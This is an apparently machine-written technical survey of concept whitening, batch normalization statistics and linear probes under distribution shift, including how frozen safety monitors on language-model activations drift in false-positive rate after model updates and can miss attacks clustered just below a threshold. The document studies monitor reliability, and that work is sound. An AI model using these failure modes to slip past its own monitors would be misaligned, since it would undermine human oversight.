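# Does interpretability built into training survive distribution shift?

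## What is fixed in training and what can change in use

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. A network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before using weights learned in training. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input, such as a photograph, or for one token, which is a word or piece of a word. This vector often has thousands of entries, and ordinary training does not specify what any of them represents.

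Researchers attach names to patterns in a network's activations either after training or during it. Most do it afterwards. They record the finished network's activations on labelled examples and look for a pattern that goes with the label, usually with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property ("this request is about hacking") from an activation. Others build the names in while the network is still learning. Concept whitening, a method for image networks, lines up named concepts with separate axes of a layer, and a concept bottleneck model makes its prediction only from scores for named concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) argued in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that methods applied after training assume a convenient geometry that nothing in training enforced. For instance, if all of a layer's activations lie far from the origin, the directions towards "dog"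 and "sofa" are nearly the same.

Concept names built into a model during training still depend on data. In concept whitening, only a set of airplane pictures ties the word "airplane" to an axis. Chen and colleagues found that at an early layer their airplane axis picked out white or grey objects on a blue background, so a yacht at sea would presumably score high on it too. A probe likewise depends on the prompts its makers collected. In use, the system receives different pictures and prompts, and the developer may replace the underlying model. The question is whether the names still fit after these changes, and whether building them in helps.

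### Batch normalization and its stored averages

The clearest case of a quantity fixed in training is an old and very common component of image networks. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, wanted to speed up training by keeping each layer's inputs in a steady range. Their method takes one entry x of an activation and computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that entry over a mini-batch, the small group of training examples the network processes together. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale γ and offset β along with its other weights.

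During training, the result for one photograph depends on the other photographs in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the trained network to always give the same output for the same input. So after training, the network replaces the batch's μ and σ² with frozen statistics, which are stored estimates for the training data as a whole, often moving averages collected during training. The layer then applies one fixed linear formula to everything it receives.

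Suppose an entry averaged 10 in training, with a standard deviation of 2. If its average falls to 6 on night-time photographs, the frozen formula gives a typical night photograph a value of −2, which was unusual in training. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed this kind of drift in an image classifier: on corrupted pictures, activations moved outside the range that later layers had received in training. They went back to computing μ and σ² from each batch in use. This gives a typical night photograph a value of 0, but its result again depends on the other photographs in its batch.

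Batch normalization treats each entry of a layer's activations separately, which Ioffe and Szegedy presented as a substitute for whitening that requires less computation. Whitening gives the activations zero mean and unit variance and also removes the correlations between entries, so it needs an estimate of how every entry varies with every other. For a layer with 512 entries, that means estimating 131,328 distinct numbers, while batch normalization needs only 512 variances. Concept whitening needs the larger set of estimates, so it has more estimates that can become outdated.

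### Language models keep their frozen quantities elsewhere

Language models mostly do without stored averages. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the subtraction and division but took the mean and variance across the entries of a single activation:

μ = (1/H) Σ aᵢ and σ² = (1/H) Σ (aᵢ − μ)²,

where H is the number of entries. Each token supplies its own statistics, and the computation is the same in training and in use. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and divided each entry by the root mean square, √((1/n) Σ aᵢ²), before applying a learned gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use this simpler version.

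Language models have only narrow protection from this problem. Both methods cancel the change if every entry of an activation triples, but they don't correct for a single entry that runs higher in French text than in English, because they don't compare one token with another. Anything fitted to that entry's English values will be inaccurate on French text.

Probes are the obvious example. Before training one, researchers often standardize the activations: for each entry they subtract the mean over the training prompts and divide by the standard deviation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes carrying both numbers unchanged to a successor model. The probe's score is then

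score = w · (h − m)/d + b,

where h is the activation, m and d are the stored means and standard deviations, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. This is batch normalization's frozen formula again, outside the network. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier probes worked on raw activations and stored no means at all. That changes less than it seems to. Multiply the formula out and the means disappear into a single constant, b − w · m/d, so a probe on raw activations has an offset that does the same job and comes from the same training prompts.

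The direction w is frozen too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that a monitor's decision rule uses one model's coordinates, and that two models with activations of equal length can still arrange them along different axes. A sparse autoencoder is also tied to one model's coordinates, because it learns its dictionary of directions from recorded activations.

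The last frozen quantity is the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement at Google DeepMind. The probe turns a prompt's activations into one score, and a score above the threshold can trigger a safety measure in place of the normal answer. A probe used this way is called a monitor.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a method was fitted on (the source) and the data it is used on (the target). A doorbell camera that announces "courier", "neighbour" or "dog" can encounter three kinds of shift.

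- **Low-level shift:** rain gets on the lens. The same visitors come to the door, but every picture is blurred.
- **Concept-level shift:** the owner moves from a village to a city. The lens is clean, but there are more couriers and fewer dogs, and the couriers now arrive on bicycles.
- **Model-side shift:** the manufacturer installs new software overnight. The pictures are as they were, and the activations are different.

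The first two names, low-level and concept-level shift, come from Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*. Their low-level examples are noise, blur and pixelation, and a typical concept-level example is bird photographs with land instead of water in the background. They define a low-level shift as one that leaves the distribution of concept scores unchanged, but they also list as a failure the case where a low-level shift changes those scores. It is simpler to define the term by the input, so that a shift is low-level if the concepts in the picture stay the same, even if the network's scores for them change.

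Shifts in text are harder to classify. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes tests on datasets translated into another language and datasets with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Substituting cartoon characters is a concept-level change. Translation doesn't change the subject matter, so by definition it is the same kind of shift as rain on the lens, even though it replaces nearly every token.

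*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) frames the model-side case as a test of whether a probe trained on one model's activations and then frozen is still accurate when the same prompts are run through an updated version of the model. In practice, the model and the prompts usually change together, because a developer who updates a model rarely keeps the same users asking the same things.

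### Three tests of a label

Papers in this literature often report AUROC and the false positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a monitor flags. To aim for 1%, a developer scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold just above 99% of the scores. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor can have a perfect AUROC and still flag every harmless input.

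A label can therefore pass or fail each of three tests separately. It passes the ranking test if inputs that have the concept still score above inputs that lack it. It passes the threshold test if the old cut-off still gives about the same error rates. It passes the reference test if the score still follows the named concept rather than something that accompanied it in training.

Suppose a monitor uses a probe to score customer messages for threats. In the source data, harmless messages score from 0 to 4 and threats from 6 to 9, with the cut-off at 5. An update to the model then adds 2 to every score. AUROC is still 1 because every threat still scores higher than every harmless message, but harmless messages that used to score above 3 now set off the alarm. Suppose also that nearly all the threats in the training data were in capital letters, and that the probe learned to detect the capitals.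 The ranking will look excellent as long as threats are still written in capitals, but the monitor will miss a threat written in lower case.

Something close to the first half of that story happens with real models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes for harmful prompts, set their thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, and then replaced the language model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million harmless prompts, that is an increase from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18, well below the 0.05 fall that Duan sets as the minimum for a big drop. The worst case was not typical, and in seven of the comparisons the false positive rate stayed within a factor of two.

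New inputs can do the same without any update. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection. At those thresholds, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. A sample of 200 is small, but they estimate that chance alone would explain a rate of only about 9%. With images, the effect depends on the strength of the shift. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that a detector of manipulated pictures stayed near its 5% target under mild changes of brightness and contrast but exceeded it under heavy pixelation and noise. Resetting the threshold on shifted pictures brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

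A detector can also have a good AUROC and still miss many attacks. One that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks against Llama-2, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, which flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it caught all of them, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the first threshold.

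The reference test is the hardest to run, because it needs data in which the concept and its companion occur separately. The airplane axis is one reason to run it, and Tehabsim and colleagues found another by accident. Their detector compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples, and the pool of harmful examples contained three stray formatting artifacts. Over 50 random draws of the bank, AUROC on that same family of attacks rose with the number of artifacts drawn (a rank correlation of 0.83), and it fell when they replaced the artifacts with ordinary harmful prompts. Some of the detector's apparent ability to spot attacks was therefore a response to the artifacts. They showed this on only one model, but the AUROC alone would not have revealed it.

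### What the evidence can settle

Mathematical results are the most certain, but they apply to the fewest cases. For example, if a shift adds a fixed amount to every activation, we can calculate the effect on a frozen mean or a threshold. We need measurements to find out whether real shifts take that form.

Controlled experiments can identify a cause because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They usually use public datasets and models of modest size. Even these experiments don't always isolate a single change. In three of the model pairs that Shire and Kim compared, the text wrapped around the user's prompt changed along with the weights, and they did not try to separate the two effects.

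Developers can test on the traffic their models receive in use. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on samples of user traffic and on long prompts of a kind absent from the probes' training data. Outsiders can seldom rerun such tests, so these reports are better evidence that a problem occurs in practice than of its exact size.

In one experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes reached 20.6–28.9% accuracy on new numbered text but only 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbering. The paper concludes that success on one kind of data does not imply success on another, and that a frozen probe's failure does not prove the information is gone. Researchers test whether the information remains by training a new probe on the target activations. When Duan did this after model updates, the new probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the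 information had mostly survived in those models but the old direction no longer matched it.

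## Theory: how concept whitening works and what shifted inputs do to it

Concept whitening is a layer that takes the place of one batch normalization layer in an image network, and its outputs are scores along axes, a few of which carry names such as "airplane" or "bed". For an activation z, the layer computes

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, the matrix W whitens the activations, and the matrix Q rotates the result so that each named concept lies along its own axis. All three stay fixed after training.

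### Whitening leaves the choice of axes open

Whitening starts from the covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and every other cell holds the covariance of a pair of entries, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Multiplying the activations by W turns this matrix into WΣWᵀ. For whitened activations the result has to be the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that requires

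WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write every solution as W = Q₁Σ^(−1/2), where Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations and Q₁ is any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. Any Q₁ works because a round cloud of points stays round when rotated or reflected. PCA whitening uses the directions of largest variance as its axes, sorted from largest to smallest. ZCA whitening sets Q₁ = I, which keeps its output as close as possible to the original activations.

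Earlier whitening layers had the purpose of speeding up training, and their designers had no use for the spare rotation. Chen and colleagues used it to attach names. They start from ZCA whitening and add Q, which is also orthogonal, so the output stays white. To choose Q, they collect example pictures for each of k concepts and look for axes q₁ to q_k that maximize

Σⱼ [average of qⱼ · W(z − μ) over the pictures of concept j], subject to QᵀQ = I.

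The objective is to make airplane pictures score as high as possible on the airplane axis, bed pictures on the bed axis, and so on, while keeping all axes at right angles. It has no term that penalizes a bed picture for scoring high on the airplane axis, so only the right angles keep the two concepts separate.

Concept whitening leaves most axes unnamed. Chen and colleagues' 512-entry layers had between two and nine named axes. *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues) is a follow-up that shares an author with the original. It objects that the network can mix anything into the unnamed axes.

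### Training the layer

Training alternates between two jobs. Most steps use a batch of ordinary labelled pictures: the procedure adjusts the network's weights to classify them better, computes μ and W for the batch, and adds both to moving averages. After every 20 such steps it holds the weights still and turns Q slightly, using a batch of concept pictures. An ordinary gradient step would spoil the right angles, so the update is

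Q_new = (I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q,

where η is the step size and A is a matrix built from the gradient so that Aᵀ = −A. For any such A, the product in front of Q is a rotation, and Q stays exactly orthogonal.

An image network produces one activation for each position in a picture. The layer treats every position in every picture as a separate sample when it estimates μ and W. Chen and colleagues get a single score per picture by taking the highest value in each small region and averaging these values.

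At inference, Chen and colleagues use moving averages of μ and W, as in batch normalization. These frozen statistics don't whiten even the training data exactly, because the average of several whitening matrices is not the whitening matrix of the combined data. Suppose a direction has the same mean in every batch, but variance 1 in half the batches and 4 in the other half. The batch multipliers are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The combined data have variance 2.5 and need a multiplier of 0.63, so using 0.75 gives an output variance of 1.4 instead of 1. Real batches differ much less than this, but Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, found it more stable to average the covariance matrices during training and compute W once at the end.

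Later work uses the same formula. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) keeps W and Q and adds a way to locate the part of the picture that shows each concept. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the layer to a network that classifies crystals.

### Two datasets behind one label

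In the main experiments, μ and W came from Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and airfields. Q came from a different collection, MS COCO, which has boxes drawn around everyday objects. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to these boxes and used the crops as their concept pictures.

Concept pictures affect only Q, because the other weights stay fixed while Q is trained. "Building in" a concept therefore only means selecting a direction among activations that scene recognition has already shaped. The network then continues learning scenes with the selected directions as its axes. If scene recognition has produced no direction for a concept, Q can only select the nearest one available. This happened with objects that were absent from the scene photographs. The "bench" axis responded to slats and wood textures, and the "umbrella" axis responded to tents.

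Because training uses two datasets, the layer is also exposed to a distribution shift during training. Subtracting μ centres the scenes at zero but not the crops, which are close-ups. To illustrate with our own numbers how this could affect the axes, suppose the crops of two concepts have average whitened activations of (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number reflects only that the picture is a close-up. The objective is highest when the axes are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. An average crop of the first concept then scores 2.8 on its own axis, an average crop of the second scores 1.4 on that same axis, and an average scene scores 0. The crops are ranked correctly, but the axis partly measures whether the picture is a close-up. Chen and colleagues don't report how large this effect is in their networks.

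### What the original experiments tested

Concept whitening had little effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues used it to replace one batch normalization layer in each of four pretrained networks, then trained the networks for one more pass through Places365. Top-1 accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.9% in the worst case and rose from 55.3% to 55.5% in DenseNet161, the most accurate network.

They then used cosine similarity to measure how well the layer separates concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 for two activations that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They averaged it over pairs of pictures showing different concepts and divided by the average for pairs showing the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. The average for different concepts alone was 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 with concept whitening.

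In a control experiment, they trained another standard network with an extra penalty for failing to classify the concepts from named entries of the layer, and the ratio only fell to 0.85. So training a network to recognize concepts does not put them at right angles. The low ratio with concept whitening is partly expected, because the layer is designed to remove correlations. But the experiment also showed that separate concepts came out nearly at right angles, and that the network with concept whitening could still classify scenes about as well as before.

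For the ranking test, they scored held-out crops of one concept against crops of the other 79. With the layer near the end of an 18-layer network, AUROC was 0.993 for "airplane" and 0.906 for "bed". With the layer near the start, the values were 0.818 and 0.692.

The early "airplane" axis responds to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and its score of 0.818 shows how well an axis can do in a ranking test on colour alone. One picture of a blue bed ranked higher on the early airplane axis than on the early bed axis, and the order reversed only when the layer was placed deeper. A picture of a sunset instead rose on the airplane axis as the layer moved deeper, perhaps, as Chen and colleagues suggest, because the network uses skies to detect airplanes. If so, the deeper axis would still fail the reference test, because it would be responding to something that accompanies airplanes, although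 sky is a more sophisticated cue than the colour blue.

What an early axis responds to also depends on how one turns its grid of values into a score. With the same concept label and the same concept pictures, the early "person" axis picked out dense textures when the score was a plain average over the picture, and dark backgrounds with vertical lights when it was the average of regional maxima.

Barton and colleagues saw similar confusion with birds. Axes in early layers often responded to the background, and even in a deeper layer, several of the pictures that most activated the axis for green napes had green leaves behind the bird. They attribute that case to noisy annotations. At one deeper layer, ordinary concept whitening reached an average AUROC of 0.670 across 36 bird concepts, compared with 0.822 for their extension, which groups related concepts. The near-perfect "airplane" score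 is therefore a poor predictor of how well concept whitening does on finer concepts.

None of these experiments tested the label on shifted data, such as blurred pictures, pictures from a different camera, or a dataset in which a concept occurred more or less often. In Chen and colleagues' medical study of 9,058 skin images, concept whitening slightly raised the accuracy averaged over benign and malignant cases, from 71.65% to 72.26%, but the training images (80%) and test images (20%) came from the same archive. Hou and colleagues also split each of their two skin datasets into training, validation and test sets. Barton and colleagues changed the number of concepts and the position of the layer, but not the condition of the pictures. Chen and colleagues came closest to a shifted test when they displayed the top-scoring Places365 scenes on axes chosen with COCO crops, but they judged the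 match by eye.

### What frozen statistics do with shifted inputs

The layer's formula is simple enough that we can derive part of the answer without an experiment. The derivations below are ours unless we cite a paper.

Let the activations entering the layer have mean m and covariance S in the target data, in place of μ and Σ. The frozen layer still subtracts μ and multiplies by QᵀW. Its output then has

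mean QᵀW(m − μ) and covariance QᵀWSWᵀQ.

If m = μ and S = Σ, the whitened outputs have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, as intended. Otherwise, the average scores can move away from zero, and the axes can become correlated or have the wrong variance.

For example, a layer might have two uncorrelated entries with source variances of 4 and 0.04. Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.2, so if we leave out the rotation for now, W multiplies the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 5. If both entries rise by 0.2 in the target data, the first rises by 0.1 after whitening and the second by 1.0. The equal changes become unequal because whitening divides each one by that entry's standard deviation in the source data.

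A shift's effect on a label depends on how many more inputs cross the threshold. If an axis has normally distributed scores with mean 0 and variance 1, about 2.3% of inputs score above a threshold of 2. Raising the mean by 0.1 increases that to 2.9%, and raising it by 1.0 increases it to 15.9%.

*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) describes the same magnification in whitened embeddings. Embeddings are the vectors that large pretrained models produce to summarize their inputs. Whitening them moves most of a vector's length away from directions that carry meaning and onto low-variance directions that the model treats as noise. A small disturbance in one of those directions can look large after whitening.

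Batch normalization also magnifies changes, but it scales each entry separately. Whitening also magnifies changes in combinations of entries that hardly vary. Suppose two entries each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Batch normalization leaves their scale unchanged. But the standard deviation is only 0.1 along the direction in which one entry rises as the other falls by the same amount, so whitening stretches that direction tenfold. If a shift raises one entry by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, batch normalization leaves both changes at 0.1, while whitening produces a displacement of 1.4. Chen and colleagues found correlations near 1 between many pairs of entries in the standard network on the skin images.

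In practice the magnification can be smaller, because their layer approximates W by repeated steps of Newton's method. The approximation needs the most steps in directions with little variance. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.04, five steps multiply the second entry by about 3.3, so the rise of 0.2 becomes about 0.66. With ten steps the multiplier is 5 to within rounding.

Whitening is meant to make the axes uncorrelated, but frozen whitening can fail to do so when the covariance between entries changes. If the variances stay at 4 and 0.04 but the covariance rises from 0 to 0.3, the covariance after frozen whitening is 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75. Both variances are still 1, so this is also the correlation. The raw entries have the same correlation in the target data, so whitening hasn't made it worse.

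Now put Q back and let the two concept axes lie diagonally between the whitened entries, at (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The displacement of (0.1, 1.0) becomes 0.78 on one axis and 0.64 on the other. Q spreads the displacement across the concepts but can't shrink it. The total length stays at

√[(m − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − μ)],

which is 1.005 in this case. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance between the old and new means. With these diagonal axes, the new covariance also shows up differently. The two concept scores stay uncorrelated, but their variances become 1.75 and 0.25. If the scores are bell-shaped, the share above 2 goes from 2.3% to 6.5% on the first axis and practically to zero on the second.

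### The same result for probes

Any linear score behaves this way. For a score w · x + b, the change from source to target is

change in mean = w · (m − μ), with the variance going from wᵀΣw to wᵀSw.

The offset b cancels out. A frozen concept axis is the special case w = Wᵀqⱼ and b = −qⱼᵀWμ, so after training the "airplane" axis is a linear probe on the activations entering the layer.

Unlike a collection of separately trained probes, whitening guarantees that every axis has unit variance on the source data and that the covariance-weighted similarity between two axes, w₁ᵀΣw₂, is exactly zero. This guarantee holds for the source covariance Σ and no longer applies when the covariance of the shifted inputs, S, replaces it.

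The average of any linear score can also move by at most the Mahalanobis distance above, measured in source standard deviations. A developer can therefore estimate m from unlabelled target data and bound the change for every probe and concept axis at that layer. If the distance is 0.1, no average score has moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. A large distance is harder to interpret, since the shift may lie in a direction that a given score hardly uses.

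For the ranking test, the form of the shift matters more than its size. Adding the same vector to every activation moves all scores on an axis equally, as the update to the threat monitor did, so AUROC doesn't change. We can't use this algebra for the reference test, because μ, Σ, m and S contain no information about whether the airplane axis was tracking airplanes or blue skies to begin with.

### When to recompute the statistics

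Replacing the frozen μ and W with statistics recomputed from the target data brings the output back to mean zero and unit variance. However, this approach has a problem that appears even with a single concept.

Suppose a concept has a raw score of 3 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and 10% of source inputs have it. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) × 3 = 0.9. The standardized scores are 3.0 for inputs with the concept and −0.33 for those without, so a monitor that triggers above 2 makes no mistakes on these inputs.

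One possible shift raises the share of inputs containing the concept from 10% to 50% without changing how individual inputs look. Another leaves the share at 10% but raises every raw score by 3.

| Target data | Concept | Raw score | Frozen statistics | Recomputed statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence rises to 50% | present | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Prevalence rises to 50% | absent | 0 | −0.33 | −1.0 |
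| Every score rises by 3 | present | 6 | 6.33 | 3.0 |
| Every score rises by 3 | absent | 3 | 3.0 | −0.33 |

After the change in prevalence, the frozen monitor still works perfectly, but the recomputed one misses every input that has the concept. Recomputing restores the monitor's original performance after the rise in raw scores, whereas the frozen monitor flags every input.

A smaller change in prevalence can have the same effect. If a share p of the inputs has the concept, recomputed statistics give those inputs a standardized score of √((1 − p)/p), whatever the raw score was. This score falls to 2 when p reaches 20%, twice the share in training, so a monitor that triggers above 2 stops working. If a batch contains no instance of the concept, only noise is left in the scores, and recomputing the statistics stretches that noise to unit variance. If the noise is normally distributed, about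 2.3% of the inputs would then trigger the monitor even though none of them has the concept.

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give a similar example in which a classifier uses the sign of a score to separate two equally common groups, centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 1. When the lower group grows to seven eighths of the data, the overall mean falls to −1.5, and restoring it to zero moves the lower group's centre up to −0.5. Under a normal distribution, the error rate within that group rises from 2.3% to 30.9%. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) gives the same explanation for failures it reports on uncorrupted photographs when each batch contained only one class.

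A developer cannot work out which kind of shift has occurred from the mean and variance alone. In the earlier example of a concept with raw scores of 3 and 0, raising the prevalence from 10% to 90% gives a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Keeping the prevalence at 10% and adding 2.4 to every raw score gives the same mean and standard deviation. When the prevalence changes, frozen statistics give the right answers and recomputed ones miss every instance of the concept. When the raw scores change, recomputed statistics give the right answers, while frozen ones give inputs without the concept a score of 2.33 and so flag them all. Any rule that uses only the mean and variance to choose between frozen and recomputed statistics must make the same choice in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

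The shape of the score distribution can distinguish the two cases, since most scores lie at the top of the range in one and at the bottom in the other. A few labelled target inputs would also distinguish them. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) says more generally that without labels from the target data there is no guarantee that new batch statistics correct for a shift, and that each batch needs the same mix of classes as the training data.

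Recomputing the statistics can do harm even when prevalence stays constant. In another example from Burns and Steinhardt, each picture has two positions. One carries the signal, with the two groups centred at 2 and 6 and a cut-off at 4, and the other is uninformative and centred at 4. If a black border sets the uninformative position to 0, the signal doesn't change and the old classifier works as well as before, but the mean over both positions drops from 4 to 2. Restoring that mean adds 2 to every value, which moves the centre of the lower group from 2 to 4, onto the cut-off, and puts half of that group on the wrong side. Concept whitening also pools positions when it estimates μ and W, so a border, a caption bar or a timestamp could shift its scores in the same way.

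Recomputing the statistics has produced both large gains and clear losses in experiments on real images. In theory, recomputing should work better when a shift moves all inputs together, as blur or a lighting change might, and freezing the statistics should work better when the shift changes which concepts occur and how often.

### Recomputing W also turns the axes

The statistics recomputed so far were a mean and a standard deviation, which shift and rescale the scores on an axis but don't change its direction. Concept whitening uses a full matrix W, and the airplane axis corresponds to the direction Wᵀq in the incoming activations. If W changes and q stays the same, the label "airplane" applies to a different direction.

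Take the layer with variances of 4 and 0.04 again, and suppose that the first entry is the concept axis for "sky" and the second the one for "airplane". In the source data the two were uncorrelated. The target data come from an airport, where they often occur together: the variances are unchanged, but the covariance is 0.3. Frozen whitening multiplies the entries by 0.5 and 5, as before. Recomputed ZCA whitening uses

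sky score = 0.54 × (first entry) − 0.53 × (second entry)

airplane score = −0.53 × (first entry) + 7.54 × (second entry),

with both entries measured from their means. Consider a picture with more sky than usual, one standard deviation above the mean, and an average value on the airplane entry. The frozen layer gives it an airplane score of 0. The recomputed layer gives it −1.06. If the picture is one standard deviation above the mean on both entries, its airplane score drops from 1.0 to 0.45. The means and variances are the same in source and target, so the new correlation between sky and airplanes is the whole cause. To remove that correlation, the layer has to subtract sky from the airplane score.

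The airplane axis takes most of the correction because ZCA whitening keeps the output as close as possible to the incoming activations, and adjusting the entry with the smaller variance moves the output less far from them. Chen and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They note that concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" may be highly correlated in practice, and suggest relaxing the method so that related concepts can share a group of correlated axes.

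PCA whitening sorts its axes by variance, so if two directions change order between one batch and the next, their axes swap, and a fixed Q would then attach each name to the other's direction. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, called this stochastic axis swapping. Because of it, a four-layer network with PCA whitening learned hardly better than random guessing on handwritten digits. ZCA whitening avoids the swap by rotating the activations back after rescaling them. Concept whitening uses ZCA, so it shouldn't suffer sudden swaps, but the gradual turning in the airport example remains.

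Sampling error also rotates the axes, even without a shift. In an experiment with artificial data, Huang, Zhao and colleagues whitened one fixed example together with 100 different random batches of 64. The results for that example varied little with batch normalization, more with ZCA whitening and most with PCA whitening. For all the whitening methods, the instability grew with the number of entries. The covariance matrix of a layer with 512 entries has no inverse unless it is computed from at least 513 activations, and one picture supplies only 49 if the last layers of the network divide it into a 7 × 7 grid.

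A developer could correct for a shift without rotating the axes by freezing W and Q and recomputing only the mean and standard deviation of each concept score. That requires estimating two numbers per concept instead of 131,328 for the layer's covariance. The scores would no longer be uncorrelated, so at the airport the "sky" and "airplane" scores would rise together, because the two appear together in the pictures. The prevalence problem would remain, because a concept that had become more common would still lose its high scores.

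## Experiments that replace normalization statistics on shifted images

In 2020, several groups tested the effect of replacing a trained image network's batch normalization statistics without changing its weights. They ran unlabelled pictures from the target data through the network and recomputed the frozen mean and variance in each normalization layer. A 2016 method, AdaBN, had already done this with all of the target data. The 2020 experiments applied the idea to low-level shifts such as blur and noise, often with only a few dozen pictures.

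The weights, the pictures and the correct answers are the same in both conditions, so a difference in accuracy can only come from the means and variances.

### Gains on corrupted photographs

Most of these experiments used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five severities. The usual score is the mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages over the corruptions. A network that makes as many errors as AlexNet scores 100.

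Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the old statistics with the new:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

The subscript s marks the training (source) statistics, and t marks the statistics of n target pictures. The developer chooses N, which sets how many pictures the training statistics count as. N = 0 discards them, and a very large N keeps them frozen. For the entry that averaged 10 in training and 6 on night-time photographs, the layer would subtract 8.67 with N = 16 and eight night photographs.

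With frozen statistics, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, scored 76.7 and classified 39.2% of the corrupted pictures correctly. With statistics from all 50,000 pictures of the same corruption and severity, the score fell to 62.2 and accuracy rose to 50.7%. With N = 0, about eight pictures were enough to match the frozen network, and the score levelled off after 16 to 32. With N = 16, a single picture brought the score down to 71.4. One picture can help because it supplies an activation for every position, and the training statistics steady the estimate. The method improved all 25 pretrained networks that Schneider and colleagues tried, typically by around 10 points.

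Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features these networks rely on are still present in the corrupted pictures. If blur or noise had destroyed them, new means and variances could not have restored the accuracy. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) directly compared a network's features for a clean picture with its features for the same picture with noise added. Recomputing the statistics from 32 pictures made the two sets of features more similar at all five noise levels.

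Benz and colleagues also argue that the stored statistics describe an image's style rather than its content. They found that two batches of different clean photographs had similar statistics, while clean and noisy versions of the same batch differed more. But random batches from a 1,000-class dataset have roughly the same mix of content, so this comparison could not show how the statistics would change if the mix of concepts changed.

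### Activations outside their training range

Nado and colleagues found that in a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, predictions became worse as corruption moved the last hidden layer's activations further from their training distribution. Recomputing the normalization statistics in every layer brought the activations much closer to that distribution.

Recomputing the statistics also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated network gives 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. Networks tend to stay confident on corrupted pictures even as they make more mistakes, and recomputing the statistics reduced this overconfidence. ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 60.28 with recomputed statistics, close to the result of Schneider and colleagues. A batch of 100 pictures gave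 nearly all the benefit.

In a smaller experiment that is relevant to concept whitening, they computed statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which reduced performance very little. The benefit therefore comes from statistics that fit the shift, which don't have to come from the current batch. A developer could recompute them once and freeze them again, so that an image's result no longer depended on the other images in its batch.

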